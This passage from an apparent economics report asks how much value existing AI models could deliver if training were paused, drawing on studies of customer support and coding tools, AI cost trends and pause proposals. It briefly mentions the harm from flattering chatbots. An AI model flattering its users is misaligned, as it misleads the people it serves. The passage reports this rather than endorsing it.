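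Among firms that survived, those with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had gained an extra 0.8 per cent in employment, 0.5 per cent in revenue and 0.3 per cent in labour productivity by 2021. At that pace, firms would need more than twenty years to make up an initial productivity loss of about 2 per cent, although the two studies measure productivity differently and younger firms did better.

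McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that firms that were already digital had a much easier time adopting AI. The surveys are good evidence that adoption can hurt firms at first. But they can't show how much of the later growth came from complements, because factory AI kept improving between 2017 and 2021 and the surveys don't record which version each plant used.

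### Customer support with nearly the same tool

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) comes closer to a case where the core technology stays fixed. It covers 5,172 customer support agents for a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company gave some agents a tool, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that read each chat and suggested replies they could use or ignore. Agents got access at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the study could compare those with and without the tool in the same month.

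The tool raised the number of problems that agents solved per hour by 15 per cent. Most of the gain came in the first month. The gain grew slightly in the second month and then stayed flat until the data ended. The tool's maker updated the model during this period, but the updates seem to have made little difference, because agents who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as agents who had started earlier.

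Agents kept learning to use the tool after the gain levelled off. Those who followed less than 20 per cent of its suggestions in the first month had increased that share by more than half by the fifth. Agents also learned from the tool. When it broke down for a few minutes or hours, those who had used it still finished chats faster than they did before they got it, and this improvement was larger after three months of use than after one. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates from them are rough.

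The total gain may have stayed flat because agents need less help as they gain experience. The tool had no clear effect on the productivity of agents with more than a year in the job. It slightly reduced the quality of the best agents' work, yet they followed its suggestions more and more often. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also suggests that AI can disrupt how the best agents work.

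The gain seems to last, at least for new staff. A chart in NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* shows that after ten months, agents who had the tool from the start were solving about 3.2 problems an hour, compared with about 2.6 for agents who never had it.

The company changed very little else. Agents had a three-hour training session and then did the same job as before. By industry estimates, call centres lose about 60 per cent of their agents each year, so much of what agents learn is lost when they leave, as happened with the weavers in Lowell. The study therefore shows what several months of individual practice can add to a tool's value, but provides little evidence of what the company could have gained by reorganizing.

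### A coding tool that stayed the same

The clearest test of an unchanged model comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Some had subscribed in 2022 to GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested how to finish the code a programmer was typing. As far as Demirer and colleagues know, its model did not change until February 2023.

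Anthropic's Claude Code, which can write and edit whole files, received several better models during 2025. The table shows how much each tool raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes), compared with similar developers a year earlier.

| Weeks after adoption | Copilot autocomplete | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 61% | 186% |
| 11–20 | 40% | 140% |
| 21–30 | 36% | 199% |

Some of the Copilot users in the table adopted it late enough to receive the 2023 update. But the gain also did not grow among developers who adopted it in its first three weeks, all of whom used the original model throughout. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain fell and then steadied while the best available models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later gains came mainly from better models rather than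 from practice.

This is the best direct evidence that the value of an AI tool may not grow much without a better model, at least for an individual user over half a year. It has two weaknesses. First, programmers often adopt a tool when they are starting a busy project, so some of the early gain may be work that would have happened anyway, and the drop as the project winds down could hide slow learning. Commits also jumped when developers adopted Docker, which has no AI, and were still 23 per cent higher after several months. Second, autocomplete leaves users with little to learn and gives companies little reason to reorganize.

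In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found a different pattern at a software company with very favourable conditions, including no limit on how much AI its staff could use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review). Pull requests per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month.

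Each developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Together, the two effects amounted to about 46 per cent by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone, which may include better models. AI users did not clearly pull further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases.

That suggests practice mattered more than better models, but the evidence is weak. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison is imprecise. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code because they produce more code overall. When He and colleagues instead tracked the average gain by time since adoption, it fell from 32 per cent after three months to 27 per cent after six, then rose to 41 per cent after nine. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose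 from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, so part of the growth may reflect heavier use rather than greater skill.

### Why more code brings less software

Large gains in coding lead to much smaller gains in finished software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools made 180 per cent more commits, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the numbered versions that users can install. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release.

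To describe these bottlenecks, Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI-written code can substitute for human effort at the next stage. Their estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means that the two are strong complements. Suppose, for illustration, that software needs only code *X* and human review *H*, with equal weight on each:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

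An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. Let *X*, *H* and output *Y* all start at 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and nothing else changes, output rises by only 21 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26 per cent.

If the company kept the same AI and found a way for its reviewers to review 50 per cent more work, output would be 68 per cent above its starting level. Without AI, the same improvement in reviewing would have added only 16 per cent. A bottleneck is therefore a reason to expect complements to add more value later, as long as people can find a way to widen it.

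At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company responded by using AI to review code as well. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. This reorganization took months rather than decades. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that is a crude measure of quality, and faults in software can take years to appear.

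Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer collections also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause of the difference. The pattern resembles electrification, when owners of existing factories found it harder to benefit from electric motors than firms that were building new ones.

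Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap. AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States but raised total code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

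### Better tools and instructions for the same model

AI developers can also improve what a model does without waiting for its users to reorganize. Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early case for this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques such as better instructions, web browsing and having a model produce several answers and choose the best. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques improved the model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computing power would have. Some techniques involve a little extra training, however, which changes the model's weights and therefore the core.

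In *The "think" tool* (2025), Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool for writing down its reasoning between steps, along with instructions and examples for using it, without changing its weights. The share of simulated airline customer service tasks the model completed rose from about 37 to about 57 per cent. On retail tasks, the tool alone raised the score only from about 78 to 81 per cent. The gains from such complements can be large, but they depend heavily on the task and on how much room the model has left to improve.

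### How much cheaper could the same model get?

Lower prices can make an unchanged model worth using for more jobs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. But people often get the lower price by switching to a newer, smaller model that matches the old one's score, so the cost would fall more slowly if nobody trained new models.

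Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to split a similar fall in price into its causes. They took the decline in hardware costs from earlier research. To estimate the effect of competition, they compared all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the running cost. They attributed the rest to better algorithms. The table applies their method to two tests. Each figure shows how many times cheaper it became in a year to achieve a given score, and multiplying the figures for the causes gives the total.

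| Cause | Science test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms, including newer models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The totals are uncertain. For the science test, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5.

Cheaper hardware would help a frozen model as much as a new one. If hardware became 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost of running the same model would fall about sixfold in five years. At Epoch AI's rate of 13 times a year, the cost of reaching a given score would fall more than 370,000-fold over the same period.

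The cost of running a frozen model probably falls somewhat faster than the hardware figure, because the algorithms row combines newer models with software that runs existing models more efficiently. Gundlach and colleagues do not separate the two. If better software made the same model 1.5 times cheaper to run each year, software and hardware gains together would cut its cost about 45-fold in five years.

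Chips may also be improving faster for running AI than general measures suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure capacity rather than price, and partly reflect how many chips companies bought.

Users might not get all of these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where the price of a particular proprietary model changed. Some older models became more expensive to use when the cheapest services stopped offering them. If companies had no newer models to sell, they might compete more on the price of old ones, but there is no precedent to check this against.

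If the best models stopped improving, they would also be expensive to run at first. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the leading model on a given test became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the newest models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. Many possible uses might initially cost more than they were worth, but cheaper hardware could gradually make them worthwhile.

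### Why national figures cannot settle the question

Output per hour in American non-farm business was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI could have contributed to this because models improved, more people used them, or existing users found better ways to work with them, and all three happened at once. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores on its index of AI capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering.

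Even a perfect estimate of AI's total contribution would not show how much came from complements, because better models and complements raise each other's value. Hidden investment in training and new procedures also makes the official figures too high or too low, depending on how fast that investment is growing.

A sudden rise in national productivity would therefore not show that an unchanged model could have produced it. Better evidence would come from companies that keep one version of a model for several years while their competitors upgrade. Some may keep an old version because they have to test and approve each new one before using it.

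## What the evidence implies for AI models frozen by a pause

A pause on training would put every company in the position of the few that keep an old model while their competitors upgrade. Supporters of a pause often argue that companies would still have plenty to gain. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems while society adapted.

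The signatories did not spell out the economic argument, but it needs four premises:

1. People are using existing models far below their potential.
2. Firms would keep building complements during a pause.
3. Those complements would add a lot of value before reaching a ceiling.
4. The gains would last as long as the pause.

All four are unlikely to be true of the same pause. A short pause would probably end before the gains ran out, but would leave little time to collect them. A pause of several decades would give firms time to reorganize, but might well outlast the gains.

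### What different pauses would allow

A narrow pause, like the one the 2023 letter proposed, stops only the largest training runs. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff explained that they did not want to ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar "Compute Pause Button", which would block training runs that need more than a set amount of computing power.

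*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader pause, led by the United States and China. Governments would limit the size of training runs, restrict research into better algorithms, and require owners to keep large groups of AI chips where inspectors can monitor them. The table compares these designs with a hypothetical full freeze, in which nobody trains or retrains any model or adds computing capacity. The limits are measured in arithmetic operations; for scale, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

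| Activity | Narrow pause | Broad pause (Scher and colleagues) | Full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training new general models | Allowed below the threshold | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, monitored above 10²² | Banned |
| Fine-tuning existing models | Mostly allowed | Banned above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Specialized small models | Allowed | Allowed within the same limits | Banned |
| More computing per answer | Allowed | Allowed, with monitoring of large sites | Only on existing computers |
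| New chips | Allowed | Allowed, but tracked | Banned |
| Software around the model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A narrow pause would halt progress only briefly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the threshold would match one that now takes 243 times as much computing. They therefore want to restrict research as well.

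Under the broad pause, the largest models would be the most completely frozen. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) imagines a pause in which each team could still update a model every year, using perhaps a hundredth of the computing used to train it. That update would take 5 × 10²² operations for gpt-oss-120B, half the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, but 10²⁵ for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the limit.

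Restrictions on computers could matter as much as restrictions on training. A separate bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including those that only run models, until Congress passes new laws. Combined with a pause on training, that would come fairly close to a full freeze. If demand for computing kept growing but supply did not, using the same model could become more expensive instead of cheaper.

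Vague rules could also stop more than lawmakers intend. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or get around their pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. With penalties like these and no clear definition of advanced AI development, a company might avoid even harmless fine-tuning.

### Are existing models underused, or just not good enough?

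In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the labour market slowly. Before a new capability has much economic effect, companies have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. In a World Bank presentation in the same newsletter, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Language models make AI code editors possible, individuals then use the editors to create simple apps, and eventually people may have software made just for them. A pause on training would freeze the language models, but people could continue with the later stages.

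Even some people who expect superintelligent AI within about a decade agree that AI will spread gradually at first. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They agreed that until AI can do virtually everything that top humans can, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they build the necessary infrastructure and learn to trust the results.

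Firms may be slow to adopt a model because it isn't good enough, so slow adoption doesn't prove that the model has much unused value. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show, and found language models mediocre at simple tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors became very good by noticing what worked, but a model forgot his preferences at the end of each session. He compared writing better instructions for it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes.

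Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him on the podcast that companies could easily collect data on white-collar tasks and would automate them within five years, even if AI progress stalled completely.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that fairly simple fine-tuning would probably solve his podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made it an easy-to-use feature. If so, part of what looked like a limit of the model was a missing complement. Greenblatt still shared Patel's doubt that firms would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without better models.

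They were discussing the models of mid-2025. Today's models are far more capable, and firms have had only months to build around them, so the unused potential has probably grown. But nobody has measured it, and we can't infer its size from low adoption figures alone.

### Would firms invest during a pause?

A pause would reduce the risk that a new model makes a firm's complements obsolete. It would also leave AI companies with spare engineers and computers. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), an investor's blog post about a hypothetical two-year pause starting in 2028, assumes that spending on training would fall by 90 per cent. Some of the unused computers would then become available to run existing models at lower prices.

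The companies that make AI applications build many of the complements, but a pause could make it harder for them to raise money. Bayesian Investor expects their shares to fall by 44 per cent when the pause begins, just as their products become less likely to go out of date.

Firms might also wait for the pause to end. In Bayesian Investor's scenario, everyone expects training to resume in 2030, so a company considering a three-year reorganization might prefer to see the next models first. The pause Sanders and Casar propose would end once a regulator was ready, which could be soon. The one Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

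These end conditions would give firms very different incentives to invest. In the earlier example, a complement costs 100, earns 30 a year and becomes useless when a better model arrives. Its owner can expect to lose 40 if the pause has a one in two chance of ending each year, but to gain 500 if the chance is one in twenty and the complement doesn't wear out first.

There is little evidence on how many firms are postponing AI projects because they expect better models, so we can't say whether an announced two-year pause would make firms invest more or less. A credible open-ended pause would be much more likely to encourage investment.

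### Models that help build their own complements

An AI model can write much of the software that makes it more useful, whereas a steam engine could not design a better cotton mill. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied code from the internet, where student versions of such systems are easy to find. They still took the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

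Cheaper software should shorten the delay before complements add value and raise the maximum value a frozen model could reach. But the model that writes the software would be frozen too. The cost of writing software would fall as people learned to use the model well, and further declines would then depend mainly on cheaper computing and better tools. Gains would therefore arrive faster than they did with electricity and would probably taper off sooner.

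Software is only one of the complements that firms need. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organizations, on real tasks. A model might write an insurance claims program overnight, for example, but the insurer could still need a year of real claims to find out where it fails.

### How far the historical comparisons hold

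Electricity is the weakest guide to how long the delay would last, because an office can start using a new program without moving or rebuilding. Old software and habits can still hold a firm back, as they seem to have done at the older factories that adopted AI, but firms can usually replace a computer system sooner than they can replace a factory.

Steam power continued to spread between 1800 and 1830 while its price stayed constant, which is encouraging for the adoption of frozen models, but the national gain was tiny. Language models should produce a larger gain, since they already suit many more kinds of work than the steam engines of 1800 did.

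Computers are the closest comparison, because their main complements were also software and reorganized work. But chips were improving rapidly during the productivity surge of 1995–2004, so the test of new logic programs on a 1999 PC is better evidence about frozen models. However, that test measured problems solved rather than economic value.

Some people expect much larger gains than these precedents suggest, mainly from robots. In the comments on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader predicted that economic growth would comfortably exceed 5 per cent a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level. He thought existing AI was already intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour and that the remaining engineering problems were fairly ordinary, but another reader was very sceptical.

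If the economy would otherwise grow by about 2 per cent a year, a frozen core would have to add 3 percentage points, twice what computing added in 1995–2004. Robots might make this possible by extending AI to work that computers barely affected. But robots take years to manufacture in large numbers, and their makers might need to train new models to control them. Scher and colleagues would allow safe models for particular uses such as self-driving cars, but a full freeze would not.

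Such forecasts are difficult even when the model stays the same, because people find uses that nobody planned. In a guide to their ideas on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and some of the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people expected soon has not materialized. Some uses that people discover during a pause could reduce the total benefit.

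### When a model's knowledge goes out of date

An electric motor from 1920 could turn a lathe just as well in 1930, but a frozen model becomes less useful as the world changes because its knowledge ends with its training data. A model frozen in 2026 would not know about a tax law passed in 2028 or a programming tool released in 2030.

Retrieval can solve much of the problem of a frozen model's outdated knowledge. Before the model answers a question, a program searches a collection of current documents and gives the model the relevant passages. The model can then read a new tax rate instead of relying on the old one. If, for illustration, 3 per cent of the answers a firm needs went out of date each year, the frozen model alone would give an outdated answer about 26 per cent of the time after ten years. If retrieval corrected nine in ten of these, the figure would fall to about 2.6 per cent.

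Retrieval works best when a short passage contains the new fact. It would help less with a change that affects thousands of small decisions, such as a new style of programming. Longer passages also take more computation to process. Fine-tuning could teach the model some of what retrieval misses, so its knowledge would become outdated more slowly under a narrow or broad pause than under a full freeze.

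People might also adapt to the model. For example, programmers could keep using the tools covered in its training data, which would preserve its value to them but slow the spread of better tools. Some of the work on complements would still go into keeping the model as useful as before, and firms would have to do more of this maintenance as the pause went on.

### Would the gains last as long as the pause?

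Frozen AI models would probably keep gaining value if the pause lasted only a few years. Output kept rising for 12 to 15 years at the Horndal steelworks and at the plant that Hendel and Spiegel studied, and Mollick expects AI to go on transforming work for 5 to 10 years without better models. Neither is strong evidence about frozen AI, but both periods are much longer than two years. To expect the same growth throughout a pause of several decades, we would need to assume that AI models can keep gaining value from new complements for much longer than any well-documented unchanged core has.

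A pause could also fail before the gains ran out. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals, especially governments, can match the best AI models within months, so attempts to keep powerful AI from spreading would steadily weaken. Scher and colleagues admit that secret projects or countries outside the agreement could defeat it. If some firms secretly gained access to better models, they could take customers from firms that relied on frozen ones.

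Governments might also restrict the frozen models. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to let people keep using existing AI, but they warn that this works only if the pause begins in time. Once companies have trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. A later pause would therefore freeze more capable models but might leave people less freedom to build around them.

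### What a pause would give up

During a pause, people could gain a lot from existing models and still lose a lot by going without better ones. In the invented example of a core that starts with a value of 100, users of the fixed core gained 72 in ten years but missed out on another 182 that an improving core would have brought.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates the value of a much more powerful kind of AI. It compares two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can fully replace human workers and researchers, and companies can run more agents by buying more computers. Sytsma simulated 2025 to 2045 a thousand times with different assumptions. The table shows annual GDP growth.

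| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, although the median difference was 2.6. By 2045, its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. If both economies grew at their median rates, Agent World's would be about 1.7 times as large.

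Sytsma did not model a pause, so these figures don't measure the cost of one. He assumed that agents would be safe and that the economy would adjust to them without disruption. He also assumed that each agent would be at least as productive as an average worker, an assumption he calls highly speculative.

Existing models can already work as agents, and a pause on training would not stop companies from running more copies of them. In Sytsma's simulations, growth depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support and how much society invested in computing. Both could keep rising during a pause, unless the pause also covered chips and data centres.

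Tool World also leaves out much of what existing AI can do. In Sytsma's equations, AI tools raise output only by helping researchers find new ideas. The equations don't include the direct gain in output when a customer support agent solves problems 15 per cent faster with AI. The extra 0.2 percentage points of growth in Tool World is therefore a poor estimate of how much frozen models could add.

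Sytsma estimates that reaching Agent World a year earlier would be worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, with substantial uncertainty. A pause that delayed such agents by a year might cost roughly that much if they would otherwise have arrived soon and been safe. The cost would be much smaller if they were still decades away, or if the pause prevented a disaster.

Bayesian Investor estimates the cost of a pause from share prices. In the central scenario, which assumes that half of AI's near-term economic value depends on new training, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 27.8 per cent when the pause begins. If only a quarter of that value depends on new training, the index still falls by 22.2 per cent. So investors might lose a great deal even if existing models could supply most of the near-term value.

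The scenario also has AI revenue rising during the pause, from $930 billion in 2027 to $1.22 trillion in 2029, an increase of about 31 per cent. Without a pause, it would reach $2.43 trillion.

These numbers come from one investor's assumptions, some of which are extreme, such as annual economic growth rising to 30 per cent by 2040 without a pause. Part of the initial fall in share prices is temporary panic. Companies outside the AI sector lose 12 per cent at first but have recovered almost completely a year later. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they leave out most of what users gain or lose.

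The length of the pause makes little difference in this model. The S&P 500 falls by 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent for a four-year one. One reason may be that regulation continues to slow AI after training resumes, so investors would lose years of future growth even if the pause were short.

### Why people disagree about the cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they support it because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. If existing models have a lot of unused value, the public would accept a pause more easily, but the argument based on extinction risk does not depend on keeping these losses small.

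If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about adoption, a short pause would do little harm at first, since firms will spend years learning to use current models either way. They nevertheless oppose strong restrictions in most cases. They argue that limits on what companies can release could deprive the public of useful tools to stop a few criminals, and they would rather improve society's defences.

*A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* records a conversation in which Cotra, an AI researcher, asked Narayanan to imagine that an experiment had shown AI could teach random high school students to make smallpox. He said he could see some version of a pause being justified, provided it would actually keep the technology from attackers.

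Patel and others think firms are waiting for better models before they adopt AI. On this view, slow adoption makes a pause more harmful, because a pause would prevent those models from being built. Programmers' output jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which supports this view, at least for coding.

Much of this disagreement is about whether better AI models need more complements or fewer. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's economic model, a better core technology leads people to build more complements. But a capable enough AI model might make some complements unnecessary. Cotra suggested to Narayanan that better models could learn skills from tasks where data are easy to collect, then apply them to other tasks, such as booking travel. Companies would then no longer need to train AI separately for each job or write special code for every unusual case.

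Patel expects a similar leap in value once models can learn on the job, and in 2025 he thought there was an even chance they could do so by 2032. A broad pause could delay that. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would still allow a company to make small updates to a model's weights, but it would probably prevent researchers from developing the new learning methods Patel thinks are necessary.
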